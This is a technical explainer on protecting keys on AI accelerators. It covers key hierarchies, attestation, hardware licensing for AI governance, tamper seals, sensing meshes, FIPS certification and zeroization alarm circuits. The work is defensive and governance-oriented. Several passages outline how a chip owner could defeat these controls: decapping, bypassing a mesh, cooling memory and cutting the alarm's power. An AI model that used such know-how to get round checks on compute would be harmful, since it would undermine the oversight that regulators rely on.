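# Tamper-Responsive Zeroization and Physically Unclonable Functions for Protecting Keys on AI Accelerators

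## The keys on an AI accelerator and who might extract them

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix calculations used to train and run neural networks. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google, Amazon and others design their own. A modern accelerator carries a few cryptographic keys, which it uses to prove that it is genuine, to check or decrypt the software that starts it, and to receive confidential data. Researchers have also proposed using keys to enforce licensing, so that a chip would run at full speed only while it has a valid licence.

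Anyone who reads the secret keys out of a chip can defeat some of these functions, and an owner with the chip on a lab bench has the best opportunity to try. Engineers have two main ways to make extraction harder. A tamper-responsive device erases (zeroizes) its keys when it detects an intrusion. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or object whose random manufacturing variations give a repeatable measurement. A chip can rebuild a key from that measurement at each power-up instead of storing the key. Hardening the silicon itself complements both methods.

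### Where a chip keeps its keys

The die is the silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The package around it protects the die and connects it to a circuit board. In large accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU, the package also holds fast memory. Links on the board carry data to the host computer and to other accelerators, and an attacker can tap them without opening the package. To reach a wire on the die, an attacker must usually remove the package first, which is called decapping.

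Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. Most firmware is stored in rewritable memory so that the manufacturer can fix mistakes after sale. The first piece to run is usually stored in memory that nobody can change, because everything that runs afterwards depends on it.

A long-lived secret needs storage that survives a loss of power and that software cannot rewrite. Chip makers often use fuse memory, in which the factory writes a bit by breaking a tiny connection, or antifuse memory, in which it writes a bit by forming one. The bits are permanent, so a key can last as long as the product. This also helps an attacker, because the key stays on the die even when the chip has no power.

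### Secure boot and attestation

Two functions use most of these keys, and both rely on digital signatures. A signer produces signatures with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them.

Secure boot is a chain of such checks at start-up. It begins at a root of trust, a component that the rest of the system has to rely on without checking. The root of trust checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware and runs that firmware only if the signature is valid. NVIDIA documents much of the H100's chain only in outline, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from patents, driver code, an NVIDIA engineer's forum post and messages intercepted between components. The chain starts with a separate controller on boards that have one, then passes through three small processors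 inside the GPU. The researchers could not observe the last handover because it takes place within the GPU.

Secure boot keeps unauthorised firmware from running. Attestation lets a remote party confirm what is running by checking a signed statement from the chip about its identity and firmware. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the procedure for the H100. It begins with a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, which the GPU includes in a signed report so that nobody can replay an old one. According to Gu and colleagues, the report holds 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks that NVIDIA has revoked none of them, and compares the hashes with reference values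 that NVIDIA publishes.

NVIDIA describes the result as cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. This proof depends on the signing key staying secret, because anyone who copies the key can use a computer with no GPU to produce signatures indistinguishable from the real ones.

### From root key to attestation key

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of an accelerator's keys. It describes a prototype by Microsoft Research and the chip company Graphcore that adds confidential computing to Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), an accelerator with 1,472 cores and about 900 megabytes of on-die memory. The root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the same board as the IPU.

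When that controller first powers up in the factory, an unchangeable bootloader draws a random number from a hardware generator and stores it in a region of flash memory that no other firmware can read. Vaswani and colleagues call this number the unique device secret. It is the root key of the design, the secret from which the controller derives its other identity keys, and it never leaves the controller, even for the manufacturer's records. At every later start, the controller goes through four steps:

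1. The first bootloader checks Graphcore's signature on a second, updatable bootloader.
2. It computes two intermediate secrets. One depends on the root key alone. The other depends on the root key and on a hash of the second bootloader. It then wipes its working copy of the root key and passes on only the intermediate secrets.
3. The second bootloader turns the first intermediate secret into a card identity key, which stays the same for the life of the card, and the second into a platform identity key, which changes whenever the bootloader changes.
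4. It derives the attestation key and wipes everything else before starting the last layer of firmware, which receives the attestation key and signs reports with it.

With KDF for a key derivation function (a one-way function that turns secret input into keys) and H for a hash, the structure is roughly:

- card identity key: from KDF(root key)
- platform identity key: from S = KDF(root key, H(second bootloader))
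- attestation key: from KDF(S, H(last firmware layer))

The one-way functions limit the damage from a software attack. Malicious firmware that takes over the last layer obtains only the attestation key for one combination of firmware. It cannot compute the root key from that key, and the next firmware update replaces the stolen key. Physical extraction of the root key does far more damage. The hashes of genuine firmware are not secret, so an attacker with the root key can compute the attestation key for any past or future firmware version and sign reports falsely stating that the card runs approved firmware.

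When an update changes a card's platform key, Graphcore cannot compute and certify the new key in advance because it never held the root key. The card identity key signs the new platform key instead. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious second bootloader could abuse this arrangement by using the card identity key to certify firmware that is not present. Their main defence is the signature check in the first step, which would prevent such a bootloader from loading.

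NVIDIA's key hierarchy resembles Graphcore's, but its keys originate differently. The factory burns a private identity key, different for every chip, into the H100's fuses. Nertney states that NVIDIA keeps the public half and destroys all copies of the private half during manufacture, which implies that copies exist outside the chip for some time. A customer has to trust that NVIDIA destroys them, whereas the Graphcore design leaves no outside copies to destroy. According to Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, the GPU regenerates its attestation key at each full reset by mixing a fused secret with firmware measurements. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. For the later Blackwell generation, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that the factory fuses into the chip and that is never exposed to software, firmware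 or the host.

A third branch of such a hierarchy would end in a key for decrypting firmware. The Graphcore prototype authenticates its firmware at start-up but does not decrypt it. NVIDIA has encrypted its firmware since the T4, a GPU from 2018, to make it harder for attackers to study the code for weaknesses, but Nertney does not say where the decryption key is stored or how many chips hold it. A shared key seems likely because it is easier to distribute one encrypted file to every card of a model, and every card must then be able to decrypt that file. A manufacturer could instead encrypt the file separately for each chip, but it would then have to manage a different copy for each one.

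The H100 also uses temporary keys alongside these permanent ones. When it begins a confidential session, it negotiates a master secret with the driver on the host, and both sides derive 44 session keys from that secret for the channels between the processor and the GPU. Resetting the GPU destroys the session keys, so an attacker must extract them while the machine is running, which isn't necessary for a key stored in fuses.

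### What each kind of key is worth

A public key used only to check signatures is not secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it from the chip. But an attacker who replaces it can make the chip accept firmware or licences that the attacker has signed. The key therefore needs protection against alteration, and erasing or hiding it serves no purpose.

A device-unique key is a secret that differs on every chip, and whoever extracts it can impersonate that chip. Impersonation can also expose customers' secrets, because customers of confidential computing hand them over based on attestation. In the Graphcore protocol, the owner of a model or dataset checks the attestation report and then encrypts the data keys so that only the holder of a fresh key named in the report can decrypt them. An impostor with a stolen attestation key can produce a report that names its own key. The model's owner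 would then send the impostor the keys needed to decrypt the model, even if the encryption has no flaw.

A shared key is the same on every chip of a model or batch, so extracting it from one chip exposes all of them. If the key decrypts firmware, the attacker can read the code and search it for flaws. The attacker cannot necessarily write firmware that the chip will accept, because the chip still checks the manufacturer's signature with a public key. But if the chip authenticates firmware with a symmetric cipher, the same secret both creates and checks the proof of authenticity, so an attacker who extracts it can forge firmware. Nertney describes "AES Authentication" of firmware on the V100, NVIDIA's 2017 data-centre GPU, and AES is a symmetric cipher. If that description is exact, each V100 contains a secret that could be used to forge its own firmware. For Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA describes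 signatures.

### When the owner is the attacker

Chip makers added these keys to commercial accelerators mainly for confidential computing. A hospital or a bank rents a GPU in someone else's data centre and wants assurance that the operator cannot see its data. The chip therefore provides a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents are hidden from the rest of the machine and its administrators. The operator is a potential attacker, but an attack could drive away its customers, and the chip's user wants the protection to work.

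Proposals to govern AI through its hardware remove that shared interest. One such proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposes a security module on data-centre AI chips that would block any chip lacking current firmware or, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. The most immediate application is export control, where a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. Another is verification, in which a developer proves to a regulator how much computation a training run used. In both cases, whoever holds the chip may have a reason to break its security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise contrasts protecting users' secrets with a threat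 model in which the users themselves may attack.

Offline licensing shows which keys matter in this setting. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme that James Petrie, one of their number, proposed in 2024. A licence is a short message that grants a chip a certain amount of work, measured for example in clock cycles. When the chip has used up its allowance it shuts down or slows down until it receives another licence. Three features prevent simple cheating:

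- The provider signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot change. The owner therefore cannot write licences.
- Each licence has a number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. The owner therefore cannot go back to old licences.
- Each licence names the device for which it is valid, and the chip compares that name with its own permanent identifier. One licence therefore cannot serve a whole warehouse.

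None of this requires the chip to hold a secret. An attacker could decap the chip, read every bit of its memory and still be unable to produce a licence, because the private key is on the provider's premises. Key protection alone, however good, would not stop an owner from escaping the scheme by altering the stored public key, the counter, the device identifier, the meter that measures work, or the circuit that slows the chip down.

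Regulators also depend on secret keys when they need to identify a chip. One proposal verifies a chip's location by timing its signed replies to servers at known places, which works only if the private key never leaves the chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who can read the key can load it onto a second chip in a permitted country and have that chip reply while the first works somewhere else.

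The protection needed depends on the attacker's budget and desire to avoid discovery. CNAS distinguishes three settings, whose definitions O'Gara and colleagues reproduce. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care about being discovered. "Adversary" here means anyone who tries to bypass the mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to evade a rule.

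The second and third settings call for different equipment. Where inspectors can occasionally visit, CNAS recommends tamper-evident devices, which show lasting signs of intrusion, as a comparatively feasible next step. These can deter a covert attacker, who has something to lose if the tampering is discovered. Against an attacker who operates openly, the chip has to resist the attack or destroy what the attacker wants.

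*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a physical attack on a single point of failure could defeat licensing in firmware. It proposes placing thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for authorisation separately, so that a determined owner would have to defeat many circuits instead of one. The proposal is for future chips and would not protect those already sold.

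### What the vendors state about physical protection

CNAS observed in January 2024 that makers of commercial security hardware do not typically design it to withstand "a well-resourced attacker with physical access". The vendors' own documents support this. The Hopper and Blackwell entries below are based on Nertney's paper and its successor, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's current generation, has entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

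| Accelerator | Home of the root or identity key | Stated physical protection | Stated exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore GC200 prototype | Restricted flash in a separate controller | Encrypted host link; protection from glitching as an aim | Extraction of secrets from the packages; physical probes; power analysis |
| NVIDIA Hopper | Fuses on the GPU | Encrypted host link; debug port disabled in confidential mode | "Sophisticated physical attacks" |
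| NVIDIA Blackwell | Fuses on the GPU | As Hopper, with encrypted links between GPUs | "Sophisticated physical attacks" |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Not given in the confidential-computing description | Encrypted links across the rack | None given in that description |

Glitching means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock, electromagnetic surroundings or lighting so that it makes an error that an attacker can exploit. Because the root of trust in Graphcore's prototype was a separate chip, an attacker could also target the board link between it and the IPU. The prototype's designers disclosed this weakness and proposed moving the root of trust onto the IPU's die in later products.

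NVIDIA's security claims depend largely on the distinction between "basic" and "sophisticated" physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur illustrate basic attacks with interposers, devices that an attacker inserts into a connection to record the traffic. Encryption protects well against these. They do not define sophisticated attacks, but Gu and colleagues give decapping to probe internal wiring as an example of what the H100's threat model excludes. Elsewhere, NVIDIA has written without that qualification that the trusted environment blocks "anyone with physical access to the servers". The white papers support this claim for an attacker who taps a cable, but not for one who can probe the chip in a laboratory.

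Neither NVIDIA white paper mentions tamper seals, intrusion sensors, erasure of the identity key after an intrusion, or a PUF. NVIDIA's account of confidential computing on Vera Rubin, which covers encryption and attestation of the whole rack, does not mention them either. Chip makers have reasons to keep countermeasures secret, so the dies may contain some that no public document describes, but a regulator could not rely on these without evidence. NVIDIA's statements also do not show how AMD, Google and Intel protect their own accelerators.

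CNAS estimated that leading firms could add adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years if they committed to the work. Nearly three years later, NVIDIA has announced nothing of the kind in these documents. This is only weak evidence against the estimate, because the firms may never have started.

The package is the remaining obstacle. Gu and colleagues argue that the dense layers of a modern GPU make decapping difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. That is a serious obstacle for a thief with one stolen card, but less of one for an owner with a thousand cards, who can ruin many while learning how to open them.

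## Tamper seals, sensors and protective enclosures

Chip makers design packages to connect and cool the die, and the packages are hard to open largely as a side effect. Makers of secure hardware add barriers that slow an intruder, record the intrusion or trigger a response to it. Banks and governments have used such barriers for decades, mostly around small circuits that produce little heat. AI accelerators produce much more heat and work in clusters of thousands, which rules out some of the usual designs.

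### What the four terms mean

O'Gara and colleagues define four terms for these measures:

- **Tamper-resistant:** the measure raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, but not all of them.
- **Tamper-proof:** the measure puts tampering beyond the capabilities and budget of every relevant attacker.
- **Tamper-evident:** the measure does not prevent tampering, but an inspector can notice it quickly and cheaply.
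- **Tamper-responsive** (they write "tamper-respondent"): the device acts on an intrusion that it detects, for example by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure.

Two of these definitions, "tamper-proof" and "tamper-resistant", depend on the attacker. A steel case may be tamper-proof against a burglar with ten minutes but only tamper-resistant against an owner with a laboratory, so "tamper-proof" means little unless the maker specifies the kind of attacker. A device can also have several of these properties at once.

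A seal that nobody inspects is still tamper-evident by this definition, because an inspector could notice the damage, but it gives no protection. For instance, a seal on a smuggled accelerator does not deter a new owner who knows that inspectors will never see it.

A tamper-responsive device can detect and respond to an intrusion as it happens only while its sensors and alarm circuit have power. Some chips check their barrier at the next power-up, but by then an attacker may have repaired or bypassed it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering the protection continuously, even during shipping, and compare this to refrigerated transport.

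A cover that an intruder can remove and replace unnoticed is at most tamper-resistant, in that removing it takes time and skill. It is not tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. The same is true of a cover whose damage can be detected only in a laboratory, if inspectors have only a torch and two minutes per machine.

### Seals, switches and potting

A seal spans a joint, such as the edge of a lid, and breaks or deforms when someone opens the joint. It needs no power. A seal can carry a feature that is hard to copy, such as a random pattern, which inspectors photograph at installation and check at each visit to detect substitutes. A seal shows tampering only at the joint, so it does not reveal a hole cut elsewhere in the case. It also fails if an intruder can lift it intact or make a convincing copy.

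In *Part II*, the technical volume of a series on hardware guarantees about AI development, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose enclosing accelerators together with a processor that checks their workloads. They acknowledge reports that attackers can defeat some Cold War seals. But they think an owner would struggle to do so on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being detected, and most data centres already have cameras that could watch for it.

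Lid switches are the simplest automatic detectors. Early hardware security modules, the protected computers in which banks keep keys, powered their key memory through switches on the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook (Anderson, 2020), attackers could cut through the casing without opening the lid, so manufacturers added photocells and tilt switches. But a maintenance engineer could switch these off during one service call and take the keys during a later one.

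Around 2000, makers of the stronger modules began to keep batteries and other serviceable parts outside a core filled, or "potted", with hard, opaque epoxy. The epoxy does not detect tampering by itself, but it forces an intruder to cut or scrape, which should leave marks. Anderson reports, however, that a patient attacker with unsupervised access can get through it without destroying the components. Maintenance is a bigger problem for AI accelerators under a licensing rule, because the engineers who service them work for the owner whom the rule constrains.

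### Conductive meshes

A tamper-sensing mesh extends detection from the lid to the whole surface of an enclosure. It consists of one or more thin conductors folded back and forth so tightly that a tool is unlikely to pass between the lines without damaging one. A monitoring circuit measures the conductor's resistance:

R = ρL/a

Here ρ is the resistivity of the material, L the conductor's length and a its cross-section. A cut breaks the circuit, which is easy to detect. An attacker may instead connect two points with a bypass wire and then cut the stretch of length ℓ between them. This lowers the resistance by a fraction of about ℓ/L, and the monitor misses the change if it is smaller than the monitor's tolerance.

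Heat makes it difficult to set a tight tolerance for the mesh's resistance. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a copper mesh that warms by 50 degrees between idling and full load increases in resistance by about 20%. A monitor that accepted this whole range could miss an attacker bypassing a fifth of the conductor. Designers can avoid this by comparing two sections of mesh at the same temperature, or by using an alloy such as nichrome, whose resistance varies much less with temperature.

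Other monitors measure capacitance, the ability of two separated conductors to store charge. For two flat conductors it is roughly C = εS/d, where S is the area over which they face each other, d the distance between them and ε a property of the insulator. Shifting a cover changes d, removing insulation changes ε, and a metal tool nearby distorts the electric field. A capacitive mesh can therefore detect an intrusion before any of its lines break. It is less sensitive to thin insulating tools, and humidity can shift its readings.

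Meshes vary widely in how well they resist attack. In the mid-1980s, IBM's µABYSS system used nichrome wire wound loosely through epoxy. According to Anderson, an attacker can expose such wires by slow abrasion without breaking them, then bypass them. IBM's later 4758, a cryptographic processor for banks, had four overlapping zigzag conductors in a urethane sheet. IBM potted the sheet in a chemically similar material so that an attacker would have trouble even finding the conductors. Anderson and his students studied the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware. Wires in epoxy remained in use elsewhere, and in 2018 the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a live chip protected this way in a commercial security token.

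A mesh cannot detect an attacker who only measures signals that leak out of the enclosure. The 4758 therefore also had solid aluminium shielding and a filter on its power supply. IBM placed the shielding inside the mesh because an attacker who could reach the shielding might cut a slot in it that would act as an antenna.

### Radio and environmental sensors

Radio sensing monitors the space inside an enclosure by transmitting radio waves and measuring how they reflect from the walls and components. Moving the lid, drilling a hole or inserting a tool changes the reflections, and the monitor raises an alarm when they differ too much from a stored reference. Radio sensing suits enclosures with ventilation openings, which a continuous mesh cannot cover. But researchers had tested only metal probes on the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite, and a thin plastic or glass tool would probably disturb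 the waves less. Fans and moving coolant could also alter the reflections, so the alarm threshold would need to allow for them.

Other sensors detect conditions that accompany particular attacks:

| Sensor | What it registers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light inside a case that is normally dark | Work in darkness |
| Temperature | Extreme cold, or unusually fast heating or cooling | Intrusion at normal temperatures |
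| Voltage | A power supply outside its permitted range | Disturbances too brief for the sensor; attacks that leave the supply alone |
| Radiation | X-rays and other ionising radiation | Mechanical, optical and electrical attacks |

Voltage sensors in an enclosure complement faster glitch detectors on the die. Temperature sensors are useful because some memory, when cold enough, keeps its contents for a while without power. Petrie and Aarne recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger the alarm independently, so that an attacker cannot disable all of them at a single point.

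Adding sensors also increases the chance of false alarms. Anderson considers temperature the worst source. Static memory can hold data for several seconds without power below about −20°C, so a cautious designer would set an alarm near that point. But aircraft holds can reach −40°C, and the alarm would then destroy the keys during ordinary air freight. Anderson's group bought cryptographic modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived.

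Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a burden in a large cluster. If each of 10,000 enclosures raised one false alarm per century, the operator would face about two a week. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such alerts could interrupt training.

### Where to draw the boundary

The protective boundary can enclose the die, the package, the circuit board, a tray of several accelerators or a whole rack. The comparison below builds on Petrie and Aarne's discussion.

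| Boundary | What an intruder must breach | Cooling and repair | Who could add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Microscopic circuits and shields | Little effect on cooling; no repair | Chip designer |
| Package | A barrier close to the silicon | Heat may have to cross the barrier; no practical repair | Chip designer or packaging firm |
| Board | An enclosure around one accelerator | Can enclose the cooler; board repairs require opening it | Board maker, perhaps a third party |
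| Tray | One enclosure around several accelerators | Air or liquid must enter; one fault can affect the tray | Server maker or third party |
| Rack | One enclosure around dozens of accelerators | Large cooling and power connections; frequent faults | System maker or third party |

A boundary on the chip forces an attacker to use advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rebuild microscopic wiring. It also protects the chip from early in the supply chain, whereas a retrofitted enclosure leaves the chip unprotected between the factory and installation. However, data leaving the chip is exposed unless the chip encrypts it.

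Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack and need less adaptation to each accelerator. But a single breach then exposes more accelerators, and a larger surface has more places for flaws. A larger enclosure is also more likely to contain an accelerator that needs repair, which is a problem because Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could open an enclosure after sealing. If each accelerator has an independent probability p of failing in a year, the probability of at least one failure among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative p of 5%, this is about 19% for a tray of four and over 97% for a rack of 72.

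An operator could seal spare accelerators inside the enclosure so that it can stay shut after a few failures. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU NVL72 rack, where the GPUs communicate through central switches, than in Google's grid layouts, where one failed chip complicates data routing.

The protected boundary can also be a whole data center. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built facilities that would protect AI models from the most capable states, partly by restricting physical access. This works when the operator wants to keep outsiders away from its models, but it gives a regulator little assurance against the operator, who controls access, unless a third party guards or monitors the site.

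Boundaries can also be nested. A tray enclosure around chips with their own shields would keep an attacker's tools away from the silicon, and the attacker would have to defeat both the enclosure and the shields.

### Getting the heat out

The B200, a GPU in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne. All of it must cross the protective boundary, as must any additional heat from later generations.

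One option is to place the barrier between the chip and its cooler. Petrie and Aarne note that it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across a flat layer is:

ΔT = Pt/(kS)

P is the power, t the layer's thickness, k its thermal conductivity and S its area. Suppose 1,200 watts pass evenly through 16 square centimetres, roughly the silicon area of a B200. A polymer film 0.1 millimetres thick, with a conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree, would then add 250 degrees, which no chip could survive. A heat-conducting compound of the same thickness with a conductivity of 5 would add 15 degrees, which would use up much of the cooling margin. If the chip drew 50% more power, the temperature rise would be 50% larger. Copper would add almost nothing, but a mesh needs insulation between its lines, and that insulation would have to conduct heat well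 too.

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and let air or liquid carry the heat out. Removing 1,200 watts with a 20-degree rise in coolant temperature takes about 50 litres of air per second, but less than a litre of water per minute. An air-cooled enclosure therefore needs large openings, while a liquid-cooled one needs only narrow pipes. Petrie and Aarne propose three arrangements:

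- **Air through metallised foam.** The foam blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and radio sensors monitor its shape. It would also resist the airflow and could collect dust.
- **Liquid pipes through the wall.** A porous protective layer inside the pipes would let coolant through but obstruct tools. Any particles in the coolant could clog it.
- **A closed liquid loop.** The coolant stays inside and passes its heat to an outside loop through a heat exchanger at the wall. This leaves no open channel into the enclosure, but the heat exchanger adds another temperature difference, and a pump sealed inside would be hard to repair.

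The closed loop looks the most secure of the three, and many of the newest racks already use liquid cooling. However, all three are design proposals that would need testing at full power with their sensors running.

### What certification requires

Buyers of secure hardware often rely on FIPS 140, the US government standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues certificates after licensed laboratories test a device. The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from the 2012 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, with some refinements. It defines four security levels, and only the top two require a device to respond to physical intrusion.

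At level 3, a device needs a strong enclosure or coating, protection against probing through openings, and circuits that erase secrets when someone opens a cover or door. It must also either respond to abnormal temperatures and voltages or pass tests showing that such conditions do not compromise its security. Level 4 requires detection and response around the entire device, so that cutting through a wall triggers erasure just as opening a door does. The device must also respond to abnormal temperatures and voltages and have protection against deliberately induced faults.

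Anderson calls the gap between levels 3 and 4 in earlier versions of FIPS 140 "huge" and says that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. IBM engineers had originally proposed six levels, but the US standard adopted the lowest three as levels 1 to 3 and the highest as level 4. Many of the better commercial products fell between levels 3 and 4.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices that had reached level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. NIST's records include three generations of IBM cards: the 4768 (*Certificate #3410*), the 4769 (*Certificate #4079*, 2021) and the 4770 (*Certificate #4558*, 2023). They also include Private Machines' ENFORCER R1, and *Certificate #3932* describes its enclosure as immediately erasing secrets after physical tampering.

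All four certificates fall under the older FIPS 140-2. Certificates under that version moved to historical status on 21 September 2026, according to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. A buyer who needs a current level 4 certificate must now look for one under FIPS 140-3, although the change does not mean that anyone has broken the devices. Utimaco's own module holds level 3 under the new version. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025) lists the ENFORCER R2, a successor to Private Machines' device, as awaiting review in September 2025 but does not give the level sought.

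Even level 4 certification leaves some important defences and versions untested. The certificates for IBM's three cards list "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. Under FIPS 140-2, this category covered defences beyond the standard's main requirements, such as those against power analysis, which infers secrets from a chip's power consumption. IBM's cards may have such defences, but the certificates provide no evidence of them. A certificate also covers only specified versions. IBM's security policy for the 4770, archived by sec-certs, applies to fixed configurations and does not allow firmware updates.

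Software flaws can also expose secrets in a device with good physical protection. The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4 under the original FIPS 140-1. But Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the host computer could use a series of permitted commands to make the 4758's banking software leak PINs or keys. Critics complained that FIPS 140 did not account for such attacks.

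A certified IBM card is also very different from an AI accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues propose new standards modelled on levels 3 and 4, with added requirements for high-performance hardware and for side channels, which are unintended signals such as power use.

### Inspection or automatic response

Petrie and Aarne think that nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, although nobody has a good estimate of the cost per device. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) concludes that governance should not depend on perfect protection. He expects commercial firms to mostly exploit weaknesses in software and licence checks, while well-funded non-state groups could also carry out selective physical attacks. States could open chips and probe or alter their circuits, but he considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands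 of chips one by one.

Ansari would make evasion more expensive than compliance for firms and non-state groups. For states, he would ensure that tampering leaves evidence, an approach modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. He rates physical inspection as deployable now and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development.

The arithmetic of inspection supports him when cheating is widespread. If an owner has tampered with a fraction f of a large stock of accelerators, and an inspector notices tampering on an affected device with probability d, then checking n random devices finds at least one case with probability of about:

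1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

Suppose the owner has 10,000 accelerators and has altered 1% of them. Checking 300 would reveal the cheating about 95% of the time if inspectors always noticed tampering, and about 78% if they noticed it only half the time. An owner who wanted to disable usage limits on most of a data centre would almost certainly be caught.

Inspection is much weaker against an owner who needs to open only one chip. The same 300 checks would have a 3% chance of including it. If it held a shared key, the owner could throw the chip away and use the key elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore need to account for every missing or supposedly broken accelerator and examine the seals on the rest. If each chip had its own key, they could at least revoke the keys of the missing chips.

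Inspection also depends on continued access. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with the consent of states and cannot disable their facilities. A government that expelled AI inspectors would still have working accelerators, and broken seals would matter little to it. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying how accelerators have been used, but want an automatic response to tampering where an agreement restricts their future use. The response must disable the accelerator before an attacker can remove the restriction, even if the owner has stopped cooperating.

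Unlike a seal, an automatic response needs power whenever the device might be under attack, and a false alarm may destroy an expensive accelerator. If an attacker bypasses the sensors, the device may also continue to report that no tampering has occurred.

Some arrangements combine the two approaches. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could regularly send a signal confirming that its enclosure is intact, and that inspectors could investigate any that stop sending it. A false alarm would then lead to a visit instead of the loss of an accelerator. The scheme would also direct inspectors to suspicious machines between random checks, but the owner would still have to let them in.

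Petrie and Aarne would begin with tamper evidence. They estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and could produce something deployable within one to three years. They would treat enclosures that could withstand an openly hostile state as a possible separate project, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security might be better placed to judge its prospects.

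## Zeroization: what is erased, how fast, and what the erasure achieves

Zeroization in a tamper-responsive device takes three steps. A sensor registers a change, an alarm circuit judges whether the change amounts to tampering, and an erasure circuit overwrites the secrets so that nobody can recover them. This protects a secret only if it finishes before the attack does:

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(erase) < t(attack)

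Here t(attack) is the time from when the intrusion first disturbs something a sensor measures to when the attacker has a readable copy. Fast erasure does not help if the intrusion never disturbs anything a sensor measures.

The electronics should easily have time to erase the key before someone cutting through an enclosure can reach it. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of active sensors at around a millisecond, while an intruder who has just broken through the wall may need minutes or hours to reach a wire that carries the key. Glitches leave less time to respond because they can last less than a microsecond. A slow intruder's best plan is usually to stop the erasure, for example by cutting the power, blocking the alarm signal or cooling the memory so that its contents persist.

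### How an alarm triggers erasure

Few manufacturers publish their alarm circuits, but two open-source designs show how such circuits can work. OpenTitan is a design for a complete root-of-trust chip, and Caliptra is a root of trust that chip makers can build into larger chips.

In OpenTitan, a hardware block called the alert handler collects alerts from the whole chip and interrupts the processor. According to OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification*, the hardware escalates on its own if the processor does not respond, so an attacker cannot silence an alarm by stalling the software. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Shutdown Module* lists four phases of escalation in the first silicon:

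1. The processor receives an interrupt that software cannot switch off.
2. Circuits that hold secrets wipe them.
3. The chip enters a "virtual scrap" state, in which it behaves as if its maker had retired it.
4. The chip resets.

The suggested settings start the wipe with no delay after the interrupt and allow ten clock cycles each for the second and third phases. If the clock ran at 100 million cycles per second, for example, the chip would reach the reset after 0.2 microseconds.

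An attacker might instead try to cut the alarm wires or hold them at a fixed value. OpenTitan sends each signal over a pair of wires in opposite states, and the escalation lines also carry a regular heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops or the two wires disagree, the receiving circuit responds as it would to an alarm. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the alert handler also describes a test message, or ping, that checks whether every alert source is still active.

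All of this depends on the chip's configuration. The suggested defaults sort 56 hardware alerts into four severity classes. Class B stands for a detected intrusion and leads to an immediate shutdown, but on production chips it contains only one alert, for an integrity error in a small memory. The sensor controller's alerts are in class C, which has no response until later code sets one. That code can come from the chip's owner, who can also change the response to class B. Owner control makes sense for a company protecting its own secrets, but under a licensing rule the owner is the suspected attacker, so the manufacturer's code would have to set and lock the response before any of the owner's code ran.

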